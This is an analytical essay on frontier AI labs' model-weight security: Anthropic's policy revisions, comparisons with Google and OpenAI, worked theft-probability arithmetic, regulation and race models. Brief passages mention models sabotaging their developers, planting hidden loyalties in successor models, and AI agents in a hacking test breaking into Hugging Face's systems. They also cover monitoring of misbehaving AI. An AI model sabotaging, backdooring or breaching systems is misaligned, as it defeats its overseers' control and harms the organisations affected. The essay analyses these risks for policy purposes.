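| 3.0 | February 2026 | Security at roughly SL4 becomes a recommendation for the whole industry |
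| 3.4 | July 2026 | Fewer employees are sure to see complete risk reports |

Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, just over a week before Anthropic activated ASL-3. Until then, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined as anyone who had access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic still promised controls against employees without such access.

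The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's reasons. One danger behind ASL-3 was that a model might help many people with basic technical training make weapons, such as biological ones. Anthropic thought those people were more likely to get around the model's refusals than to obtain stolen weights, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to the risk. The other danger was that a model might sabotage the company's work from inside, which doesn't require theft.

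These reasons make sense for terrorism and sabotage, but less so for Chinese espionage, where one well-placed employee may be enough. The standard also excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, because the company expected tests to show that the models concerned would add little to such states' ability to do harm. It judged the danger by the damage a thief could do with a model, not by how many months of the Western lead a theft would erase.

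Anthropic called the change a minor revision. Critics replied that it had quietly weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. Outsiders can't tell how large the exception is because they don't know how many employees can get access to the systems in question. Karnofsky later said that some colleagues had expected ASL-3 to stop even skilled technical staff with authorised access, which he thought unrealistic in the time they had. His account makes it plausible that the difficulty of meeting the broader standard contributed to the change, along with the reasons in the changelog. If Anthropic had kept that standard and missed it, its policy would have required substitute measures or a pause.

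### Why Anthropic stopped promising state-level security alone

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic still promises to maintain ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do. But it moved security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. This recommendation applies to models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons and models that could automate the research of large, top-tier teams.

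Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Third, the company might be unable to meet the higher requirements without collective action. Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

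Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would pass the higher thresholds within two years. He saw only two plausible ways to make the weights safe from state attackers in that time. Anthropic could pause AI development, potentially for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be much the same. For example, it might have to restrict its models to a few very limited uses.

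The problem he describes is preparation time. A lab that already has an isolated network might work a few per cent slower on it, but a lab that has to stop until it has built one makes no progress in the meantime. In the worked example with an eight-month lead, the follower would catch up after the leader had paused for about ten months, and by then even perfect security would be too late to protect the lead.

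Karnofsky also thinks the old promise damaged Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had passed a high threshold could have forced the company to stop, so people were under enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. A lab afraid of its own security rules may become less honest about how dangerous its models are, and a calculation of research speed leaves out that risk.

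In Karnofsky's account, the promise did not even motivate staff well. They had worked urgently towards ASL-3 because they could see how to reach it. ASL-4 seemed so remote that they could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline would not arrive soon. He concluded that a public target helps most when it is ambitious but achievable, and that the effort spent on protecting weights from states might do more good if it went to broader, less impressive protection.

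He also does not think that pausing alone would persuade others to stop. He expects a long period in which Anthropic can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. A pause during that period would probably make the company look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future situation, but he does not think Anthropic should commit to it in advance.

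Karnofsky works for Anthropic, which would have to bear these costs, so his estimate deserves some caution. RAND supports it for SL5, which it considered impossible in 2024, but the case is weaker for SL4. Anthropic illustrated the difficulty by quoting RAND on SL5, yet the standard it changed to a recommendation was roughly SL4, which RAND did not call impossible. Anthropic can partly answer this objection, because it had already written in version 2.2 that models able to speed up AI research dramatically might need more than ASL-4.

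### What critics made of the change

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, Williams and Freund say that Anthropic weakened its promises about future security but did not lower its existing protections. They disliked the update at first, mainly because Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which they think makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

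Williams and Freund became more positive after a closer look. Anthropic could have honored its promise and fallen behind, or left the promise in place and later used an escape clause. Versions of its policy since 2.0 had allowed the company to relax its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund thought it better to admit the problem openly than to retain a promise the company would not honor.

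But they see no reason for Anthropic to have promised so little in return. It could have committed to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, for instance. A lab could make the same kind of commitment for security and keep it without risking a pause. This would also be easier to check than a claim to have stopped spies, who may never be detected.

The blogger thezvi is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and thinks the policy will have some influence on Anthropic but sees little in it that would bind the company. Since Anthropic can change the policy at any time, readers have to trust the company. Other critics saw a broken promise. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic never meant to commit unconditionally to pausing on its own, but he accepts that it is responsible for giving many people that impression.

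After giving up the promise, Anthropic made clear in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. On November 30, 2026, it postponed a new frontier model by six weeks, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. The aim was to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, not to protect the weights from theft. Six weeks without a release also sets a lab back much less than years without development.

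Secrecy can reduce the number of colleagues who are able to check safety work for mistakes. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which was still listed as current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026), contains a small example. Anthropic had previously promised to share complete reports on its models' risks with all staff who have regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and gives the others a minimally redacted version, because some of the information is so sensitive that it needs more compartmentalization.

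### The test of an isolated research environment

Anthropic has replaced its old promises with goals published in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals are not hard commitments, but the company reports on whether it has met them and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it has failed to meet it.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes ideas the company was considering in February for what it calls "moonshot" security research, intended for a time when the world's best-resourced attackers may target it. The ideas were to vet staff in high-risk jobs continuously, allow even its own researchers to reach models only through software that conceals the weights, and identify its most valuable algorithmic secrets and protect them better.

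By April 2 the company had chosen two projects. The first would simulate, on a very small scale, how its main work would run under extreme security, with isolated networks and limited outside connections, to find out "what the productivity impact would be". The second would verify that a model's answers came from a particular set of weights, so that an intruder could not secretly swap in an altered model. It would not stop an intruder from copying the model.

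Anthropic gave itself until May 15 to list the components an isolated environment would need and complete a first analysis of costs and timelines. On May 5 it moved the deadline to September 30 because it wanted to use the same people to speed up ordinary improvements across the company. After early discussions, it was also "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

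In its update of October 19, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of both projects. It had built prototype environments and run real kinds of work in them to test the effect on productivity. It had looked into the systems that would take longest to adapt for work without outside connections, and had begun regular use of some of the controls it had identified. It had not given much attention to the corresponding physical security.

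The update contains no figure for the loss of productivity. Even a figure from a small test would be very useful for judging premise 3. It would probably be too low, because a prototype can show how much longer a job takes on an isolated network but not which ideas a team would miss by talking to fewer colleagues. For now, Brundage's essay and Anthropic's policy documents contain judgements about what a lab loses by adopting strong security, but no measured slowdown at any level.

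Anthropic plans to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon, and this may be where isolation is least disruptive. A finished model only has to receive questions and return answers, while researchers constantly bring in new code, data and tools. The company did not say in October whether it had become more optimistic about isolating its research.

Anthropic's ordinary security improvements are due by July 1, 2027. They now include the physical security of data centres, which matters more as the company builds its own. By January 2027 it also wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI models search them for signs of spies, disloyal staff and misbehaving AI. This monitoring may slow researchers less than restricting their access would, since they can keep working while it runs.

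### Sharing the cost

A lab that pays the full cost of strong security gets only part of the benefit. If hackers steal a model and the public never finds out, the lab may keep its customers even though the country loses its advantage. Brundage therefore thinks governments should help pay, as they do for other research whose benefits spread beyond the company that does it.

He suggests tax credits for chip makers that bring confidential computing to market sooner, and a promise to consider such features when awarding government contracts. Governments and charities could also pay for well-documented software that lets a lab's staff query and retrain models without being able to copy them. Companies would still have to adapt the software to their own systems, but they would not have to build it from scratch.

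Costs may also fall with practice. Brundage's example is single sign-on, which lets employees use one secure login for many programs and makes their work safer and easier. He says nobody knows how quickly the cost of protecting weights will fall, and thinks the way to find out is to run trials and share the results. In the meantime, a lab can apply its strictest rules to only a few models, so that most staff rarely have to work under them.

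These replies work best for engineering costs. Once someone has built a good tool for using weights safely, the next lab can adopt it for much less. Sharing tools does little for researchers who can't discuss a problem with the right colleague, or who have to leave because they fail a background check. Government help might even cause more researchers to leave if it came with the clearance rules that Brundage thinks labs can't accept.

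Money also can't make up for much lost time. A 2027 grant for new chip features may do little for a lab that needs them in 2028, which supports Aschenbrenner's case for tightening security early and gradually.

An agreement between countries could also reduce the cost. In version 3.4, Anthropic says that the necessary level of security depends on which attackers remain outside a credible system of safety rules. States and companies inside the system would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. If China joined, Anthropic might need less security to prevent a catastrophe. It would still need strong security to keep its lead, because a Chinese lab that followed every safety rule could use a stolen model to catch up.

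### When AI does the research

Some AI safety researchers think that even SL5 will be worth the burden on a lab once AI does most AI development. They want protection against top state attackers by the time AI makes research about ten times faster, and the same protection for algorithmic secrets soon after. They also want to stop intruders from using a lab's models on the lab's own chips, for instance to develop weapons, which they could do without copying the models.

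The catch-up model gives a rough estimate of how much slowdown strong security could justify. Suppose AI makes the leader five times faster, so it makes 60 months of progress a year, while the follower makes 8 through its own research. If the follower steals the leader's AI model and has enough chips to become five times faster too, it makes 40. Ignoring other leakage and the immediate loss of the existing lead, the leader would gain 20 months a year on a follower with the stolen model and 52 on one without it. Preventing a theft that was otherwise certain would therefore justify a slowdown of up to 53%, because the leader would still make 28 months of progress a year and gain 20 on the follower.

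If the follower has only enough chips to double its speed, the same protection justifies a slowdown of only 13%. Both figures halve if security only halves the chance of theft. China's chip shortage therefore makes extreme security harder to justify, even if research is automated.

Strong security might also burden the lab less by then. AI agents don't need visas, carry phones or take jobs with competitors, and thousands of them can work inside a closed network. The people who direct them would still face restrictions, but losing an hour of their time would matter less if the agents kept working. But the agents would have to work without the open internet, and the lab would have to control what they sent out.

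Sceptics doubt that a lab's weights would be safe even if it made every sacrifice that strong security requires. A model has to remain in use to be worth anything, and some people with security experience think no company could keep using a file and also protect it for two years from a leading state that had made stealing it a top priority. They also expect companies to reject the isolation and supply-chain rules that SL5 requires, and to adopt weaker substitutes under the same name. If they are right, a lab could give up much of its speed and still have its weights stolen.

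The speed-up may be smaller than it sounds, because ten times as much research labour does not produce ten times as much progress if experiments still have to wait for chips. In that case, stolen weights would help a Chinese lab less, so SL5 would be worth less to an American lab.

A lab that accepts the case for SL5 has to build the defences before it has the models that justify them. In its October roadmap, Anthropic said its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Even its programme of ordinary security improvements isn't due to finish until July 2027.

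## Whether one lab's security helps while other labs stay exposed

How far one lab's security protects the Western lead depends on its competitors' security, because several American labs have models of similar ability and thieves who fail at one can try another. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (July 2025), Karnofsky gives the example of ten companies with similar models, three of which have made their weights almost impossible to steal. A state that can't steal from those three will steal from one of the other seven. He thinks there is almost no safety benefit until all ten are protected.

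The argument suited his employer, since Anthropic stopped promising state-level security on its own seven months later. But anyone can check the arithmetic.

### Five labs and one thief

Suppose five Western labs have equally good models and a state attacks all of them. Each attack has a 40% chance of success, and the result at one lab doesn't affect the others. The chance that all five attacks fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the state has about a 92% chance of getting at least one model. Suppose the labs then improve their security one by one, each cutting its own risk to 5%.

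| Labs secured | Chance that the state steals at least one model | Reduction from the latest lab to improve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | |
| One | 88% | 4.5 points |
| Two | 81% | 7.2 points |
| Three | 69% | 11.4 points |
| Four | 51% | 18.0 points |
| Five | 23% | 28.5 points |

The last lab to improve reduces the overall risk about six times as much as the first, though its defences may cost the same. Even after all five labs improve, the overall risk is 23%, because their small individual risks add up.

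This affects how much of a slowdown is worth accepting for security. In the earlier worked example, theft supplied 10% of the follower's progress. If the amount stolen falls in proportion to the chance of a theft, securing one lab cuts the follower's progress by only about 0.5%, while securing all five cuts it by 7.5%. The five labs could then all slow down by up to 7.5% and still widen the lead. If only one lab slows down, the West doesn't slow, because four equally good labs continue at full speed. The secured lab falls behind them, while the West as a whole benefits from slightly less theft.

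Securing one lab helps less if attackers choose the easiest target. A state with the staff for only one operation will pick the least protected lab. Its chance of success stays at 40% while the first four labs improve, and falls to 5% only when the fifth does. A state with more staff might shift the team targeting the secured lab to the other four. If that raised its chance of success at each of them from 40% to 45%, securing the first lab would lower its chance of succeeding at one or more labs only from 92% to 91%.

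Real labs also share weaknesses. They use much of the same software and many of the same chips, and Amazon and Microsoft run other companies' models in their data centres. A flaw in these shared systems could expose several labs at once, and fixing it could protect them. A large cloud company that improves its security may therefore do more for the Western lead than a single lab can.

Karnofsky's objection is weaker for algorithmic secrets. A thief who has stolen one model gains little from stealing another that is about equally good, but may still learn from the second lab's methods if they differ from the first's. A lab that guards its methods at least keeps those from being stolen. This helps less when labs use similar methods, and researchers who move between American labs make their methods more similar.

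### Why tampering is different

Karnofsky contrasts confidentiality with integrity, which means preventing an attacker from planting a hidden loyalty in a model or breaking it. He argues that if attackers sabotage seven of ten companies, the world still has three reliable sources of AI, and he would be very glad to have three instead of none.

In the five-lab example, suppose each lab has a 40% chance of being sabotaged. On average, three labs escape. Each lab that cuts its risk to 5% raises that average by 0.35, whether it is the first to improve or the last.

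The odds also favour the defenders if the attacker's aim is to stop Western progress. With five equal labs, a saboteur has to succeed at all of them, whereas a thief needs only one, because any lab that escapes sabotage can continue to advance. Even with no improvement in security, the chance of all five being sabotaged is only 1%.

A lab can also profit from integrity, meaning protection of its models from tampering, even if other labs don't follow. Karnofsky suggests that a company could win customers from its rivals by showing that its own models are sound and theirs are open to sabotage. Customers have less reason to care whether China has a copy of the model they use. He had been considering shifting emphasis from extreme confidentiality to extreme integrity, partly because integrity also protects against AI itself, since a model that does a lab's research could plant hidden loyalties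 in its successors.

The benefit grows this steadily only if it depends on the number of trustworthy models. If one sabotaged model could cause a catastrophe, for instance because thousands of companies let it write their software, nearly every lab has to be secure, as with theft. Customers also need a way to tell a sound model from a sabotaged one, and such a method may not exist yet for attacks planted in training data.

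Karnofsky's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised a stranger objection, that better protection against tampering could remove a useful deterrent to racing. A paper from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, suggests that fear of sabotage might discourage the United States and China from racing. Karnofsky thought this was possible, but he also thought each side might keep going with a model it distrusted because it feared the other would do the same.

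### When one lab is well ahead

Karnofsky's example assumes that the companies' models are similar. If one lab is far ahead, its security can protect much of the lead even when every other Western lab is exposed.

Suppose the leading lab is eight months ahead of the best Chinese lab and six months ahead of the next Western one. Stealing the second Western lab's model would cut China's gap with the leader to six months, while stealing the leader's model would close it. The leader can therefore keep a six-month lead by protecting its own model, even if the second lab's is stolen.

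Suppose the leading lab is six months ahead of the second lab, and China is certain to steal from the second lab and also attacks the leader. If the attack on the leader has a 40% chance of success, the expected Western lead over China afterwards is 60% of six months, or 3.6 months. If the leader cuts that chance to 5%, the expected lead rises by 2.1 months to 5.7, even though the second lab did nothing. If the leader were only one month ahead of the second lab, the same improvement would add about a third of a month.

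Securing the leading lab helps preserve a lead over China only if its models are better than those of the best exposed lab, and only while it keeps improving them. Six months after the leader builds a model, the second lab will have one as good, and China can steal that instead. By then the leader should have a better one.

Released models may be a poor guide to these margins, since a lab can hold back a much stronger model. Margins could also grow quickly if one lab automated its research before the others. If AI made that lab's research five times as fast as the others', it would gain four months on them every month. A lab close to that point has the strongest reason to pay for strong security even if the others don't, and it would have to start before it knew it would win.

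### What the labs promise now

Nearly all the company policies that METR compared contain some commitment to protect model weights, but this is little evidence of how secure the weakest lab is. The important details are which attackers each lab means to stop and what it has to do if it can't stop them.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, is the most specific about attackers. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could help people make biological weapons or carry out severe cyberattacks. This is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google accepts that states might want a model that is good at hacking, but thinks the benefits of stronger security probably wouldn't justify the lost innovation, because society can adapt and use AI for defence. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially sped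 up AI progress, and level 4 for one that can do all the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. Google's levels follow RAND's security goals but not RAND's lists of measures.

Google reasons much as Karnofsky does. It says its recommended levels will be "of limited social utility" unless the entire frontier field adopts them. A model that misses its level can still go ahead if Google judges its security adequate, for example because it matches the security of similar models elsewhere. This makes sense for a lab with close competitors, but less sense if Google is well ahead, because its own defences would then protect a real lead. If every lab may stop at the level of its peers, no lab has to improve first. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new level 2+ but found that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with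 little outside accountability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. For High models, the company requires a long list of standard security practices, including layered defences, strict limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. It says these controls protect against "external and internal adversaries", but names no RAND level and doesn't say whether they are meant to stop a state, so it's unclear from the list whether OpenAI is aiming for SL2 or SL4.

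OpenAI makes a much stricter promise for Critical models, which is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls for them. But it may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. Google's policy requires only that it match the competitor.

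| Lab | Attackers the promise covers | What happens if security falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups for most dangerous models; typical state operations only for models that can replace a whole AI research team | Work can continue if Google judges its security adequate, for example because it matches that of similar models |
| OpenAI | Outside and inside attackers, with no level named | No release of a High model without sufficient safeguards; a halt to development of a Critical model until OpenAI has set standards for it |
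| Anthropic | Criminals, corporate spies, most employees without access to the weights, and untargeted state programmes | Anthropic reports noteworthy lapses publicly; it promises a delay only in certain competitive situations |

OpenAI had to apply its Critical rule in the summer of 2026. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had critical cyber abilities, and that it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI was already tightening security after AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

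The slowdown affected only part of OpenAI's training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. The largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold on August 18, along with many smaller jobs that did not yet meet the new security rules. The company said the changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The large run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 1 the company confirmed that Astra was Critical, and released it two days later.

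OpenAI was mainly trying to stop criminals from using Astra for attacks and to stop Astra from breaking into systems by itself. It did not list theft of the weights as a third danger, but it isolated research computers more strictly from the internet and, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), encrypted saved copies of the model. Both measures would also hinder a thief. A lab may therefore get some protection against theft from work it has to do anyway to control its own models, and that work is worth doing even if every competitor stays exposed.

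Anthropic has made promises that fit the arithmetic surprisingly well. They apply to models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic is ahead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. That argument would be along the lines of its industry-wide recommendations, which for these models include security at roughly SL4.

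Anthropic also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and it can't. It would then be the fifth lab in the five-lab example, whose improvement cuts the risk by 28.5 points. Between these two cases, when competitors are close behind and poorly protected, Anthropic does not promise to delay or to reach SL4. This is also when a single lab in the five-lab example has the least reason to pay for SL4. Anthropic's plans for its models at that level still include ambitious security research, monitoring of all its critical AI development and risk reports that an outside expert reviews. The weakness is that Anthropic decides for itself which situation it is in.

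The other main Western companies add to the uncertainty. xAI's security promise covers only thieves who don't work for a state, which is less than the China argument requires. Meta, unlike Amazon and Microsoft, scored zero for weight security in Wang and colleagues' study. Meta and the French company Mistral have also published the weights of many of their models. If one of five equal labs publishes the weights of its best model, a rival's chance of getting a model that good is 100%, whatever the other four spend on security.

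### What the law adds

A law could remove the disadvantage of going first, because it would apply to every lab at once. To protect the Western lead over China, it would also have to require enough security to stop a state attacker. California and the European Union both have rules on the security of advanced models, but neither requires that level.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders who might copy or change them. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The fine makes a voluntary promise riskier to break, but each company still decides how much to promise, so a lab that aims only to stop criminals can comply fully.

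The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign the code must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders, non-state outsiders and any others the company expects. A regulator could argue that a leading lab should expect Chinese intelligence, but the code doesn't specify SL4 or an equivalent. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, although the Act still applies to companies that don't sign.

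The code could raise security over time because signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, defined as one at the forefront of research and practice that "goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR, 2025). If regulators read this phrase strictly, a lab that improved its security would raise the standard for the rest. This would work against Google's allowance for matching similar models.

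In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both sets of rules. The company lists encryption, approval by several people for access to weights, staff screening and limits on outgoing data, but does not say which outside attackers these measures should stop. For the EU, the document is only a public summary, so regulators may see more. But the public can't use it to check whether OpenAI is prepared for an attack by a state.

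These rules also serve a different purpose from preserving the Western lead over China. OpenAI's document concentrates on severe harm, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The theft of a model could lead to such an incident. But a theft that only helped a Chinese lab catch up by eight months might not count as severe harm under the document, even though it would matter a great deal to Washington.

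The federal government dealt with OpenAI informally in the summer of 2026. In June it asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and in August OpenAI voluntarily told it about the Astra delay. Neither step gave other labs a security standard to meet. Federal officials are better placed than California to judge what it takes to stop Chinese intelligence, so a requirement to protect against foreign governments would probably need their help.

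### Which labs have to take part

The argument for security commitments doesn't require every Western AI company to make them. If China is eight months behind the leading lab, stealing a model from a lab seven months behind the leader gains it only one month, while stealing from a lab one month behind gains it seven. The labs that matter are those whose best models, including unreleased ones, are within a few months of the frontier. The cloud companies that hold copies of those labs' weights matter just as much.

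According to the American agencies' September advisory, Chinese labs distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, so Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI would be an obvious core group. Other companies would have to join as their models came close to the best.

China does not have to agree to any of this, since its efforts to steal the models are the reason for the defences. But each lab needs some assurance that the others are doing their part. A lab could promise to reach SL4 once the other three had made the same promise, so that it would not pay heavily for a small benefit. Anthropic's promise to match well-protected competitors already comes close to this. Such promises work only if the labs can check one another's security, but labs have good reasons to keep the details private. Outside auditors, or a government agency with access to all four, could confirm that each lab had reached the agreed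 level without revealing its defences to competitors.

Exempting even one lab would make a theft much more likely. If three of the four labs cut their risk to 5% and the fourth stayed at 40%, the chance of at least one theft would be 49%. If the fourth also cut its risk to 5%, that chance would be 19%.

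## Whether a longer lead makes AI development safer

Even if the leading labs secure their models and the Western lead over China grows, AI development becomes safer only if somebody uses the extra time for caution, which is the argument's fourth premise. Western labs could instead use it to compete with one another. China might also respond to being shut out in ways that make the race more dangerous. The secrecy that protects a lead also makes it harder for outsiders to see how a lab uses it.

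### What a lead could buy

Aschenbrenner thinks the margin a lead provides for safety work will matter most once AI can do AI research. He argues in Situational Awareness that even a few months' lead could then give a country a decisive military advantage. If China stole a model with that ability, he expects it would rush ahead without the precautions an American project would want to take, and the United States would have to take enormous risks to stay ahead.

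A month of lead may be worth much more once AI is roughly human-level than it is now. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a few months with such AI could yield millions of person-years of work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, do a million researcher-years of work in a year, or about 83,000 in a month. But the paper uses this example to show how fast AI's capabilities could grow, and copies working on capabilities can't work on safety at the same time. An extra month helps safety only if the lab assigns a good share of the copies to safety work.

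A lead might also help in negotiations. Karnofsky thinks the United States could get a better deal with China if it had a big lead and said it was worried about the risks than if the two were nearly tied. In a close race, a country might win by breaking the deal. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, describes a deal in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the follower agrees in return not to pursue a dangerous technology. When being first is very valuable, this works only if the gap between them is within a certain range. Secrecy may also help, since a leader can't trade discoveries that have already leaked.

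China would have more reason to accept a long American lead if it believed the United States had limited aims. Karnofsky says he would not be excited about a lead whose purpose was to "crush everyone" and impose American values on the world. He has wondered whether the United States should announce a more modest goal of getting through the arrival of powerful AI without big changes in the balance of power.

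### A lead over China is not a lead over everyone

Anthropic is unusual in having promised to use a lead for safety. It promises in Appendix A of its Responsible Scaling Policy to delay development if it alone has, or will soon have, a model able to automate AI research. The delay would last only until Anthropic no longer believed it had "a significant lead".

The promise applies only if Anthropic leads all competitors, including American ones. If the best Chinese lab were eight months behind Anthropic and OpenAI were one month behind, Anthropic would have no clear evidence that it was alone at the frontier, so it would not have to delay. That would still be true if better security increased the lead over China to twelve months. A Western lead over China may therefore never trigger the promise, however long that lead becomes.

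Security could make the promise harder to trigger, because Anthropic needs "clear evidence" that nobody else will soon have such a model, and that evidence will be harder to get if competitors hide their strongest models. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

The same arithmetic applies to labs that have made no such promise. A lab that is one month ahead of its nearest Western competitor can pause for about a month before it loses first place. To use the rest of an eight-month lead over China, all the leading Western labs would have to slow down together, through an agreement or a law.

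A longer lead might make such a law easier to pass, because fear of China is one of the main arguments against slowing American companies down. But politicians who see the lead as a national achievement may prefer to extend it. Premise 4 therefore holds only if Western labs or governments cooperate, and security alone does not make them cooperate.

### Whether labs slow down when they are ahead

Karnofsky doubts that most labs would choose to go slower. He thinks too many companies either don't believe in the risks or accept them, whereas many people describe the AI race as one in which everyone would like to slow down but nobody dares to go first. On Karnofsky's view, a company that gained a few extra months over China would mostly use them to build a better product.

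The best evidence against him is the six-week delay that his own employer, Anthropic, announced on November 30, 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, so delaying it slows development as well as release.

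Anthropic was in a strong position when it did this. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had described it as the company winning the race. In February, when it dropped its promise to pause alone, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (reported in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). This fits the idea that a lab slows down when its competitive position allows it.

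But it is only one case, and a lead may not have been the reason. In September, Amodei (2026) had called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* because AI had been advancing extremely fast since the summer and work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. OpenAI also slowed down Astra in August because the model's hacking abilities were dangerous. Danger may therefore explain the slowdowns so far better than a lead does. Even then, a longer lead would help if it let a lab that saw danger stop for longer.

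Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, though it gives a company more influence over how others behave. A leader that takes precautions may still push its competitors to work faster, so how long it delays its own work is a poor measure of the effect on safety.

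If every Western lab stopped for six weeks, the pause would use up between a sixth and a third of a lead of four to eight months. If only one lab stops, the others can maintain the Western lead, but they also continue to build the kind of models that the paused lab is worried about. Amodei wants laws that would set a pace for the whole industry. According to Karpf, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf does not want Amodei to decide how fast AI should advance, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A company in first place would also benefit from a rule that slowed everyone equally, so someone other than the leader needs to write such laws.

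### What race models say about leads

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of races in which competitors can gain speed by giving up safety. The best-known one for AI is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them.

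Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to it, and letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s. It has no reason to cut corners unless winning is worth more. The leader can therefore keep first place with a safety level of up to

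s = Δ/e.

A lead of 1 equals the advantage a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. If enmity is 0.8 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 25%. Doubling the lead raises this to 50%, and a lead of 0.8 lets the leader take every precaution. This result is the clearest formal support for premise 4.

The result depends on the generous assumption that the leader wants only to win and to avoid a disaster. It has no investors and gains nothing from finishing early, so it spends its whole lead on safety. People doubt that real labs would do this.

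The lead in the formula is the gap between the top two teams, whichever countries they are in. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and e, the chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five, because the top two are likely to be closer together. These percentages are not forecasts, but they show why protecting a lead over China may do little for safety if several American labs are close together.

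American labs may mind losing to one another less than losing to China, though. If so, a close American competitor would leave the leader more room for caution than an equally close Chinese one. With a lead of 0.1, the model gives a safety level of 12.5% at an enmity of 0.8 and 50% at an enmity of 0.2. This is a rough extension of the model, because Armstrong and his colleagues gave every pair of teams the same enmity.

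*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the state with the better score is more likely to win but may still lose. In this model, a race is decisive if a small advantage makes a big difference to the odds. With an advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time when the measure of decisiveness is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 10. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to raise a state's chance of winning.

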